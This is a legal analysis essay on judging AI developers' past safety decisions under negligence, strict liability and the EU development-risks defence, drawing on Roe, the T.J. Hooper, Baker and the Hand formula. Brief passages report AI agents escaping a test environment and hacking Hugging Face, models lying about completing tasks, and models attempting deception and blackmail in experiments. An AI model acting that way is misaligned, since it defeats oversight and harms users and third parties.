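# Judging past AI safety decisions when standards of care have changed

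## How past AI safety decisions come to be judged

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) makes safety decisions such as which tests to run on a new model, which safeguards to add, and whether to release it. A court or regulator may later have to judge whether one of those decisions was acceptable, usually after somebody has been harmed. By then, often years later, developers test and protect their models differently. In principle, the decision should be judged by the standards of its own time. Courts have long dealt with this problem in cases about cars, machinery and medicine, but the gap between old and new standards grows much faster with AI because developers revise their safety practices within months.

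Suppose a developer tests a model in March 2026 with the methods then in use, finds no serious fault and releases it. In the autumn other developers adopt a new test that would have exposed a fault. The following year the fault leads to an injury, the injured person sues, and in 2031 a jury hears the case. The jurors know about the injury and about the test, which by then is routine. They have to decide whether releasing the model in March 2026 was careless.

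Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment. Megan Garcia, for example, sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. By June 2025, the case had progressed only as far as a federal judge's refusal to dismiss it, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). Courts will also be working with doctrines that developed around more stable technologies, as an article in Corporate Compliance Insights points out.

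### Negligence, strict liability and the reference date

The central legal idea is negligence, which is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The plaintiff must show that each of these is more likely true than not.

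The standard of care is the level of precaution the law requires of a person or firm in given circumstances, which in an ordinary negligence case is reasonable care. Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, a law firm's copy of a California jury instruction, directs jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, applies this objective test to people who build AI models and concludes that a court would expect all of them, including unpaid hobbyists, to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows.

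Foreseeability limits this. It concerns whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Only the general kind matters, so a developer cannot escape liability by showing that the exact chain of events was a surprise. But Van der Merwe and colleagues call the concept "nebulous and pliable", and observe that courts sometimes label an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair or undesirable for other reasons.

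Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. American courts impose it on some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and the European Union imposes it on producers of defective products. Under a purely strict rule, changes in the standard of care would hardly matter, since even a careful defendant would be liable. But few rules are purely strict. American product liability, according to Choi, now rests mostly on ideas of reasonableness similar to those in negligence law. It is also unsettled whether an AI system counts as a product.

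The reference date is the date whose knowledge and practice a court uses to judge a decision. California's instruction on reasonable care does not mention a date, but the word "situation" implies one, because a developer's situation in March 2026 included the tests and research of that time. One model may have several reference dates, because a negligence case can cover its design, testing, release and later maintenance, which the developer decided on at different times.

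### Who decides

In a private negligence lawsuit, the judge states the standard of care and a jury ordinarily decides whether the defendant met it. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced suits accusing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of negligence that led to a 15-year-old's death and harmed other people's mental health. Similar suits by families were still before a San Francisco court at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims end in settlement, so many such cases will never reach a jury, and courts get few chances to say what reasonable care in AI development is.

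A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general announced suits against the company on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November over a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its attorney general wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Attorneys general can also apply pressure without suing. After the same incident, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

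A judge may well decide a suit like California's against OpenAI without a jury. The suit relies partly on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2020), the California Supreme Court confirmed that the attorney general may seek civil penalties under that law and ruled that defendants have no right to a jury in such cases. The state constitution protects jury trial only for the types of claim that juries heard in 1850, according to At the Lectern's *No jury trial right in government's consumer protection action for civil penalties* (2020). Federal law can give defendants a right to a jury in civil penalty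 cases. Margulies (2020), in *California High Court Imperils Jury-Trial Right in Civil Litigation*, cites *Tull v. United States* (1987), where the US Supreme Court found that right in a federal action over water pollution.

An attorney general's case may also depend on something other than care. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. A court tests such a charge by comparing what the company told the public with what it was doing at the time, so later changes in safety practice matter little. They matter more where the attorney general calls the practice itself unfair.

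Regulators enforce requirements that a legislature or agency has already set. Officials make at least the first decision about whether a company has complied, and they bring enforcement actions when it has not. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulatory enforcement over private lawsuits if they had to pick one, but in 2024 they found little if any regulation of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in the United States. States have since begun to regulate it. New York's RAISE Act, for example, takes effect in January 2027.

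A regulator can act before anyone is injured. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket but is not liable in negligence. Unless a legislature has provided otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient to defeat a later private claim, so a developer could pass an official's review and still lose before a jury.

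### What can change after the decision

Knowledge of the risk can change. In the example above, perhaps nobody in March 2026 suspected that such a model could have such a fault. Courts are wary of assuming that people already knew what was learned later. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported American decisions in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, using ChatGPT to help with the research and drafting. In one of those decisions, *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the court held that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. Developers of frontier AI may still find it hard to plead ignorance of broad categories of danger, since many experts publicly warn of serious misuse and many of the companies acknowledge the possibility. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect those statements to count towards foreseeability.

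The available precautions can change while knowledge of the risk stays the same. A developer may have known for years that a model could misbehave but had no practical way to catch it until a new test became available. Evidence from after the event has a more legitimate use here, because a precaution that became standard later may have been feasible at the time. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiff use a later industry standard to show that a safer design had been feasible, but not to show what the manufacturer should have known.

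What society tolerates can also change without any new discovery or invention. Car makers once argued that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, while injured people replied that the technology existed. Hurwitz and Lu describe a consensus that took decades to form. As late as 1966, in *Evans v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court was considering a manufacturer's argument that car design need not account for injuries in collisions. People already knew by then that cars crashed, but they became less willing to accept the resulting injuries as the driver's problem.

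This last kind of change is probably the hardest for a court to correct for. An expert witness can testify about what researchers had published by March 2026, or which tests a developer could have bought or built. No witness can do the same for the public's attitude to AI risk at that date, and jurors in 2031 will bring their own attitudes. AI Frontiers describes the norms around AI as still forming, so the public's attitude may be hard to determine even in 2026. Jurors are also subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known.

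The categories also overlap. A new test is a precaution, but it also produces knowledge, and once most developers run it, the public may stop forgiving developers that do not.

### How quickly practice has moved since 2023

Safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for assessing and limiting serious risks from their most capable models, are the clearest case of a changed standard. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model evaluation organisation METR, companies began to publish these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Eight months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing them.

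The rules inside a framework move as well. METR's *Published company policies* lists the versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework of the AI company Anthropic:

| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 |
| 2.1 | March 2025 |
| 2.2 | May 2025 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 |
| 3.1 and 3.2 | April 2026 |
| 3.3 | May 2026 |

The list also includes version 3.4. Someone judging an Anthropic decision from March 2026 would need version 3.0, which the company replaced the following month. Version numbers show that the rules changed, but not how much or whether they became stricter.

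A single event can also change practice. After the July 2026 incident, and before California sued in November, OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. A court that hears the case will therefore find the company working under different safeguards from the ones in dispute.

Developers' practices differ even on a single date, and a court looking for the normal practice of late 2025 would have found a wide spread. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six organisations, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had made the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework. The frameworks that had been published differed widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks, calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already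 in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. These scores rate published documents, and a company's laboratory practice may be better or worse.

### Two fairness concerns

Punishing a developer for failing to act on something nobody could have known seems unjust and may also be pointless. Choi argues that if developers do not know how to prevent a harm at reasonable cost, strict liability gives them no useful information and only penalises them, though critics who think AI is not ready for public release may want that penalty. Negligence law is more lenient, and on Choi's account a reasonable developer need not build in cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. European product law is strict, but it has a development-risks defence for producers who show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical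 knowledge available at the relevant time.

The opposite worry is that developers who could have known about a risk will choose not to find out. If a court looked only at what a company actually knew, the company could protect itself by testing less. This is plausible because awareness of a risk can count against a defendant. In Garcia's suit, according to fathomai, the court let the negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the chatbot's developers were aware of the risks when they released it. The law's main answer is the objective standard. Choi writes that a developer who pleads ignorance of a commonly used technique will fail, because a reasonable developer would have known it.

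The judgment depends heavily on what a reasonable developer would have looked for at the time. A developer who released a system in March 2026 has a strong excuse for missing a fault if the test that exposes it had appeared in only one research paper that February, but a very weak excuse if most competitors were already running the test. Cases are harder to judge when two or three leading companies used the test, the rest did not, and the developer being judged had heard of it and decided to wait.

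## How courts find the standard of care that applied at the time

In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable person would have done with the knowledge available when the defendant acted. The best-known English authority for this rule is *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). Two men had spinal anaesthetics for minor operations on 13 October 1947, and both were left paralysed from the waist down. The England and Wales Court of Appeal had to decide whether the anaesthetist, Dr Graham, or anyone else at the hospital had been negligent.

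The anaesthetic came in sealed glass ampoules. Germs on the outside of the glass could contaminate the needle, so the hospital's senior anaesthetist had begun storing the ampoules in phenol, a disinfectant, and Graham copied the method. He knew that phenol would be extremely dangerous if it leaked in through a crack, and he inspected each ampoule before using it, but he did not know that glass can have cracks too fine to see. Phenol had seeped through such cracks into both men's anaesthetic and destroyed the nerves that controlled the lower half of their bodies.

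All three judges cleared Graham and the hospital. Experts had testified that competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know about invisible cracks, and the first British warning appeared in a textbook in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said the court "must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". He added that by 1954 it would be negligent not to realise the danger, which the accident itself had first revealed.

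Ignorance was not a complete excuse, because Lord Justice Morris judged Graham by what he ought reasonably to have known as well as by what he knew. The medical literature of the time was therefore important, though it contained little to help the two men. Some other hospitals stained the disinfectant a deep colour so that a leak would show, and Graham's lawyer conceded that this would probably have revealed the contamination. But Graham had never heard of the method, and the only British paper that anyone traced on storing ampoules in disinfectant did not mention it.

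Lord Justice Somervell observed that Graham needed only to speak a sentence to a nurse to get the dye. He counted this in Graham's favour, because a doctor with any idea that dye might prevent an injury would have had every reason to ask for it. Somervell also thought it would be wrong to infer negligence merely because some other hospitals used dye.

### When a whole industry is too lax

An American court had been less forgiving about a precaution that only some firms used. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered the case of two tugs that were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale blew up off New Jersey and two of the barges sank. The tugs' owner had not supplied radio receivers, and the crews' own sets were out of order, so the tugs missed the weather reports that had led other tows to take shelter.

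The court held the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but never defines what is prudent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In Hand's view, some precautions are so imperative that a firm cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else omitted them too. Whitney reproduces the passage, which made the case famous, in *The T.J. Hooper*, an abridged text for economics students.

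The facts were less extreme than that passage suggests. Hand found no general custom about radios either way. One shipping line supplied them, and the others relied on their crews for them, if they relied on anyone. Some people had thought the device necessary, and that was enough for Hand to conclude that they were right and the others "too slack". So although he stated the general principle that a court may condemn a practice the whole industry follows, he did not need it to decide the case.

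A developer that skipped a safety test which two or three competitors already ran would do worse under Hand's reasoning than under Somervell's. But the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. March gales were common on that coast, and a radio was an obvious way to get warning of one, whereas Graham knew of no danger that the dye would have guarded against. When a danger is common knowledge, a few firms' use of a precaution is good evidence that the others could have used it too. Otherwise, the court also has to ask whether the others had any reason to look for a precaution.

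Hand was not especially careful about dates. He wrote that an adequate radio "can now be got at small cost", which describes the market in 1932, four years after the gale. A court that made the same slip could badly misjudge an AI safeguard that was expensive when the developer released its model and cheap by the time of the trial.

### Employers who knew more than the average

Knowledge of a danger often builds up gradually, with no single publication marking when it became known. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court had to find the standard of care for such a period. The claimants were knitting workers in the English Midlands who blamed factory noise for their hearing loss.

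An official code of practice from 1972 gave 90 decibels as the highest acceptable noise level over an eight-hour day. The code included a warning that this limit would not remove all risk, and by 1976 employers could use published tables to estimate the danger at lower levels. Mrs Baker had worked for 18 years at about 85 decibels, roughly a third of the sound energy of 90. She lost her case even though the trial judge accepted that the noise had slightly damaged her hearing and that her employer could have discovered the risk.

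The courts relied on a test from a 1968 case, *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold*. An employer may follow a recognised practice unless it is clearly bad, but must "keep reasonably abreast" of developing knowledge. An employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. In a 1984 case about noise in shipyards, Mr Justice Mustill added that courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". He also recognised that an industry may regard some known risks as inescapable until knowledge, technology or social awareness changes.

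The trial judge used papers from the period and witnesses' accounts of their own past advice to find out what reasonable employers had been doing. Engineers testified that they had told clients to meet the 90-decibel limit. Notes from a 1976 seminar series on the conduct of the "reasonable and prudent employer" contained the same advice, and factory inspectors had concentrated on workplaces above the limit. The judge concluded that an employer with average knowledge could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a government consultation paper made new European rules widely known.

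Two larger companies, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had looked into the matter further. The judge found that by early 1983 they understood that noise below 90 decibels would harm some workers and that they ought to act. Courtaulds had opposed a draft European limit of 85 decibels because of its cost, without arguing that the risk was small. The judge held both companies responsible from five years earlier than the rest. He admitted that this was unattractive, since it left firms with safety departments worse off than "those who wallow in relative ignorance".

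The Supreme Court split over whether the judge was right. Lord Mance thought that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had read the same published material as everybody else and merely formed a stricter opinion of it, and he saw no reason to penalise them for that. He would have accepted a higher standard if their extra resources had produced new knowledge. Lord Dyson replied that the companies were liable if they failed to act once they had concluded that the official limit was no longer acceptable. There was no majority for Lord Mance's view, so the judge's dates stood. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reported that the court restored his decision by three votes to two. The two companies owed no damages in this case, because none of the workers who sued them had proved that noise in their factories caused hearing loss.

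Different judges, working from largely the same evidence, had by then chosen very different dates from which an employer that failed to protect workers at 85 to 90 decibels was negligent:

| | Employer with average knowledge | Courtaulds |
|---|---|---|
| Trial judge (2007) and Supreme Court (2011) | Start of 1990 | Start of 1985 |
| Court of Appeal (2009) | January 1988 | Late 1983 |
| Lord Mance's own view (2011) | Start of 1990 | End of 1988 |

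The dates for Courtaulds are about five years apart. A five-year error would be very serious in an AI case, because published safety frameworks have existed for less time than that.

The judges also disagreed about how long an employer should have to act on new knowledge. The trial judge allowed two years to set up a hearing protection programme. The Court of Appeal allowed six to nine months, because it thought employers should already have measured the noise, but the Supreme Court accepted the two years. That would be far too long for a safeguard that an AI developer could add in weeks. Some allowance is fair, though, because no developer can adopt a test on the day a research paper first describes it.

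The judges also disagreed about how much weight to give proposed rules. The Court of Appeal saw the draft European limit of 1982 as a strong sign that the old standard would not last. Mance answered that it was only a proposal, and that the European Commission had withdrawn it in 1984. Under his approach, a draft AI law or technical standard would not determine what reasonable developers had to do, although a company's response to the draft might be evidence of what it knew.

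### The Hand formula

Knowing which dangers a defendant should have foreseen does not settle how much it had to spend on preventing them. The Hand formula, which Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), is the test that a precaution was required if its cost was less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Under the *Stokes* test, an English court makes much the same comparison by weighing the likelihood and seriousness of an injury against the expense, inconvenience and probable effectiveness of the precautions.

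Suppose a developer could spend $2 million a year to monitor how people use its model. It estimates that, without monitoring, there is a 3.8% chance each year of misuse that would cause $50 million of harm. Assume for now that monitoring would prevent all of this harm. The expected loss is 3.8% of $50 million, or $1.9 million a year. This is less than the cost of monitoring, so the formula does not require the developer to monitor. It would require monitoring if the chance of misuse were above 4%, which is $2 million divided by $50 million.

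| Estimated yearly risk | Expected yearly loss | Did the formula require monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | $1.9 million | No |
| 4.0% | $2.0 million | Break-even |
| 4.2% | $2.1 million | Yes |

Raising the estimated yearly risk from 3.8% to 4.2%, an increase of about a tenth, reverses the result, and so does keeping the risk at 3.8% and raising the estimated harm from $50 million to $53 million. Nobody can measure the risk of a rare AI accident this precisely. A 3.8% yearly risk means one accident in about 26 years, and a 4.2% risk means one in about 24. Measuring a risk near 4% to within 0.4 percentage points from accident records alone, with the usual 95% confidence, would take roughly 9,000 independent years of observations. The developer's estimate must therefore rest mainly on judgment, and so must any estimate an expert gives the jury. A juror who knows that the accident happened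 needs to raise the risk estimate by only slightly more than 0.2 percentage points to find the developer negligent.

The result also depends on which precaution the court considers. If monitoring would have stopped only three-quarters of the harm, the threshold rises from 4% to about 5.3%, which helps the developer. But the plaintiff may propose a cheaper precaution. Monitoring only the riskiest users might cost $600,000 a year and prevent $950,000 of the expected loss, which is half the total. The formula would have required this limited monitoring but not the full programme, so a developer that rejected the $2 million option and did nothing would have a poor defence.

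The probability in the formula should be what a reasonable developer would have estimated on the reference date. In *Roe*, the dye cost almost nothing and the harm was terrible, so the formula would have required the dye given what was known in 1954. But in 1947 a competent anaesthetist had no reason to think that an inspected ampoule could leak, so a reasonable estimate of the probability was near zero and the formula did not require the dye. The developer's own estimate is not conclusive either. If a careful competitor with the same information would have estimated 6%, the expected loss was $3 million, and the developer should have monitored.

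### Few firms, private knowledge and disputed methods

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than most industries whose customs courts have had to assess. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes it as the work of a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The trial judge in *Baker* could compare Courtaulds' understanding with that of the great majority of employers. Among five developers, a test that two use is neither customary nor unusual, and one company can shift the average by changing its practice.

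The comparison group matters for the same reason. Each of these companies has above-average knowledge compared with everyone who builds AI models, and so might have to take above-average precautions, but perhaps none of them would if courts compared them only with each other. Choi suggests that courts would compare a developer with others of similar knowledge and skills, and that someone who builds models might have to meet the standard of a person with a doctorate in machine learning. That favors the narrower group, but it leaves a court with very few firms to compare.

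Much of what those firms know is also private. In *Roe* the court could use a textbook to date the warning. Frontier developers use their most powerful models inside the company, where outsiders may not see what goes wrong. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 METR report in which companies answering a questionnaire reported failures that included models lying to users about having completed a task. The general problem was already public, because OpenAI had published test results in August 2025 in which models falsely claimed to have completed tasks. But a court would still need to find out what each company had seen for itself and when, and most of that evidence would be in the company's own files.

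Developers can also reasonably disagree about the same results. In some experiments, models in artificial scenarios have attempted deception and blackmail, and Ramakrishnan notes that experts dispute what these results mean. Suppose that one company treated them as a serious warning and another thought the scenarios were too contrived to matter. On Lord Mance's view in *Baker*, the first company would only have formed a different opinion from the same evidence, and a court should not hold it to a stricter standard for that. On Lord Dyson's view, a company that decided the danger called for action but then took none could be liable.

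### Whether voluntary standards already count

Written standards might give courts firmer evidence of the standard of care. The main American example is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that such voluntary standards already carry legal force. They reason that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely by common practice, so a court could treat NIST's guidance as evidence of what was reasonable.

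Their main precedent is *The T.J. Hooper*, in which they say the court overrode a common practice of doing without radios. That is an overstatement, because the opinion found no custom about radios. The case also fits their claim poorly. It lets a court demand more than the industry does, but it gives no particular authority to a voluntary document.

*Baker* is better support, though English decisions do not bind American courts. The 1972 noise code was guidance, and following it was enough to protect an average employer until the late 1980s. Dyson explained that a code should not have this effect if industry lobbying weakened it, everyone involved grew apathetic about the danger, or it fell behind the science. Any AI standard more than a year or two old is obviously open to the last objection, so following it might give a developer little protection. A developer that ignored a current standard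 would have to explain why.

A more serious difficulty is that the NIST framework has no numerical limit like the one in the noise code, which let an inspector with a meter check whether a factory complied. Choi pointed out in 2024 that NIST lists broad principles such as safety, fairness and explainability but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". NIST also acknowledged a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Experts therefore disagreed about how to measure risk as well as how much of it to accept.

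The strongest objection to relying on ordinary negligence law for AI is that there may be no settled standard to which a court can hold a developer. Choi points to ordinary software as a warning. People have long tried to define reasonable software development but still disagree, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others. Choi saw some grounds for hope in AI because its developers are relatively few and use similar techniques. But in 2025 the published frameworks of leading companies still differed widely.

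Negligence law remains workable despite this objection. Courts have to decide the cases people bring, whether or not there is a settled standard, and Hand wrote that they "must in the end say what is required". But a developer cannot know in advance which test a jury will expect, and the jury has no fixed limit, like the 90-decibel line, to stop it from working backwards from the injury.

For the same reason, a vague framework is more useful for some claims than for others. A developer that never assessed a model's risks would struggle to defend itself against almost any version of the NIST guidance, but it would be hard to use the guidance to condemn a developer that ran one of several competing tests. Kierans and colleagues, drawing on nuclear power, want to strengthen the framework by adding detailed templates for good governance and requiring companies to document how and why they traded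 risks off against other goals.

Choi's alternative is the customary care standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. Under this standard, a professional is liable only for departing from an established practice in the field, and courts accept a minority school of thought even if most practitioners reject it. Expert witnesses would have to explain what developers do, and obviously unacceptable practices could still lead to liability. This would make the standard at a past date easier to prove, because a witness can describe what companies were doing in March 2026 more reliably than what they should have been doing. The danger, which Hand identified, is that an industry could set a low standard for itself and then rely on it. A handful of AI companies could do this more easily than the medical profession, which is large and whose customs no single hospital controls.

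### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Most legal scholars who have written about AI liability favour something stricter than negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, and regards its flexibility as an advantage because it can cover harm that other rules would miss. Product liability generally depends on a company selling or distributing something, so it may not apply if a model causes harm while its developer is using it internally or after someone steals it. A general duty to take reasonable care can apply in both situations.

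Under negligence, a court can also consider how AI benefits people other than the developer. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Under a completely general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay, even though the same lessons help many honest users. In the Hand formula, the benefits those users would lose if the developer restricted the model are part of the burden of the precaution. Supporters of strict liability reply that governments could subsidise useful AI instead, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would enact a precise enough subsidy.

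A narrower proposal would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan objects that a court would have to distinguish, for example, carrying out a cyberattack without human help from finding weaknesses in complicated code, and could do so only by asking how much risk each capability creates and what justifies releasing it. Courts applying negligence law ask those questions openly, but they have to answer them with estimates as unreliable as those in the monitoring example, so negligence law's sensitivity to benefits is less useful in practice than in theory.

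At present, a careless defendant is often not liable for purely financial or emotional harm. If a company's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or its chatbot sexualises conversations with a child, the victim may have no claim against anyone. One of the two legal changes Ramakrishnan proposes would extend the developer's duty of care to cases where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

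The second change would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging a teenager to commit suicide, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of the developer's carelessness. The jury could then infer carelessness from the behaviour or, in a stronger version of the change, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Either version would help plaintiffs when there is no settled standard, because they would no longer have to start by identifying the test the developer should have run.

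Ramakrishnan justifies the inference by arguing that such a serious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either neglected a precaution that would have revealed the problem or knew about the problem and released the model anyway. *Roe* shows a third possibility. Denning thought that the two men's injuries called for an explanation, and the hospital gave one. He thought somebody must have handled the ampoules carelessly, but nobody could reasonably have foreseen that this would paralyse a patient, because the staff had no reason to know about invisible cracks. The inference is therefore only as strong as the tests that existed on the reference date. It is convincing for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because developers have known about that danger for some time and can test for it. For a kind of failure that no one had seen before, it could lead a court to judge the developer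 with hindsight, especially if the developer had to prove that it had not been negligent.

Neither change would fix what Ramakrishnan considers a basic flaw of liability law, that it discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. Under the trial judge's reasoning in *Baker*, a developer that studies a danger early may have to act on it years before competitors that did not look. Lord Mance's approach would protect a company that had merely formed a stricter opinion, but not one whose research had uncovered new facts, even though finding new facts is the main purpose of safety research. The objective standard limits the benefit of ignorance, but only for dangers that a reasonable competitor would have found. Ramakrishnan concludes that changing the liability rules cannot solve this, and that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make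 developers investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

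## The defence that a defect could not have been discovered

Reasonable care was enough to clear Dr Graham in *Roe*, but it does not protect a producer under the 1985 European directive on defective products. The producer can still avoid liability through the development-risks defence, by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A court hearing this defence must therefore assess what people knew at the time, even though liability under the directive does not depend on fault.

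### Thalidomide and the 1985 bargain

The defence goes back to thalidomide, a drug a German company began to sell without prescription in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and about 4,000 babies in Germany were born with malformations, according to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*. European governments began discussing a common law on defective products in 1969 and 1970, with the scandal in mind. Negligence law can leave an injured person without compensation if the company did nothing wrong. Liability without fault would solve that problem, but governments then had to decide whether companies should be liable for dangers nobody could have found.

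A 1976 draft of the European Product Liability Directive would have made manufacturers liable even for undetectable defects. In 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting them from liability for such defects, and the member states argued over the point until they compromised in 1985. Article 7(e) of the final text created the defence, but Article 15 let any state exclude it. The preamble justified the defence as part of "a fair apportionment of risk" between producers and injured people, but conceded that some states might think it gave consumers too little protection.

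The makers of thalidomide might not have been able to use the defence. Izquierdo Grau writes that the company marketed the drug without running animal or human trials. If so, its ignorance would not have helped it, because the defence depends on what science could have revealed. A court would have had to decide whether the tests available in 1957 would have exposed the danger to unborn children.

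### What the producer must prove

The injured person must first prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Under the 1985 directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In an English case about a baby's sleeping bag, an elastic strap sprang back and its buckle hit a child in the eye. Lord Justice Chadwick held that it was irrelevant at this stage whether the manufacturer knew or ought to have known about the hazard. The defence applies only after the court has found a defect.

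The main guidance on the defence comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute made the defence depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission, the EU's executive, complained that this wording had turned strict liability back into negligence, because a producer could win by showing it had followed its industry's standard precautions. The court dismissed the complaint because no British court had yet read the statute that way, but it also explained what the defence requires.

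The defence depends on the objective state of knowledge in any industry, including the most advanced knowledge, and the court presumes that the producer knew all of it. This is much harsher than the rule in *Roe*, under which only the knowledge of competent anaesthetists counted. If the hospital had been a producer relying on the European defence, it would also have had to deal with anything that glassmakers or physicists had already published about invisible cracks in glass.

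The knowledge must also have been accessible. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* recounts a contrast drawn by Advocate General Tesauro, the court's adviser on the case. An American university publishes its research in an international journal in English, while an academic in Manchuria publishes in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it would be unfair to presume that a European producer knew about the Manchurian research. The court adopted the requirement but admitted that it "raises difficulties of interpretation", which it left for national courts.

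Tesauro's example is out of date, because anyone can now find a Chinese paper online and translate it in seconds. In 1997 a producer might have had to visit a library or order a paper copy. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises companies on product claims, concludes that producers can no longer realistically argue that published research was inaccessible. The firm thinks the problem now is the volume of research. A search for papers on measles and encephalitis would have found a few hundred in 2000 and tens of thousands by the time the firm was writing. Many published findings are also unreliable. In a 2016 survey, 70% of researchers had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment.

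Neither point is much of an excuse for an AI developer, whose staff read the field's research as part of their job and whose models can search and summarise papers. Cases involving unpublished knowledge are harder. A test result in a competitor's private files is less accessible than the Manchurian paper, which a determined reader could have obtained. But if a developer's own unpublished results show that it found a defect, it can hardly prove that the defect was impossible to find.

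Disputed research also makes the defence hard to apply. If one team reports that a training method makes models deceptive and most experts doubt the result, a developer could reasonably side with the majority under negligence law. But the European court asked about the most advanced knowledge, which only a minority may hold, so a warning that turned out to be right could defeat the defence even if few people believed it at the time. Hindsight is most dangerous in these cases, because by the trial everyone knows which of many conflicting papers was correct and can easily forget that the others once looked just as credible.

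The producer must prove that no knowledge accessible at the time would have revealed the defect. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the producer loses. The evidence may also be old, since the EU's rules give an injured person ten years from the product's release to sue, and up to 25 if the injury is slow to appear. Hogan Lovells warns that, apart from the published literature, much of what is online at a given date will be impossible to reconstruct a few years later. Much AI safety research first appears in blog posts and company reports, so a developer that wants to be able to use this defence should save a dated copy of what it could find when it released the model.

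The European defence depends only on whether the defect could have been discovered. It allows no time to respond and makes no exception for a defect that was expensive to find. In negligence, by contrast, the employers in *Baker* had two years to act once the danger was clear, and under the Hand formula a costly precaution may not be necessary. A single paper from the month before would usually defeat the European defence if it was accessible and showed how to find the fault, even though a developer might not be negligent for missing it.

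### Risks that everyone knows about and no one can detect

Sometimes a producer knows that a few of its products are dangerous but cannot tell which. Courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers this.

In the High Court case *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), 114 people sued the English and Welsh blood services after catching hepatitis C from blood and blood products. About one bag of blood in a hundred carried the virus. The services said this risk was unavoidable in a natural product. The claimants replied that patients were entitled to expect clean blood, whether or not the services could have done more.

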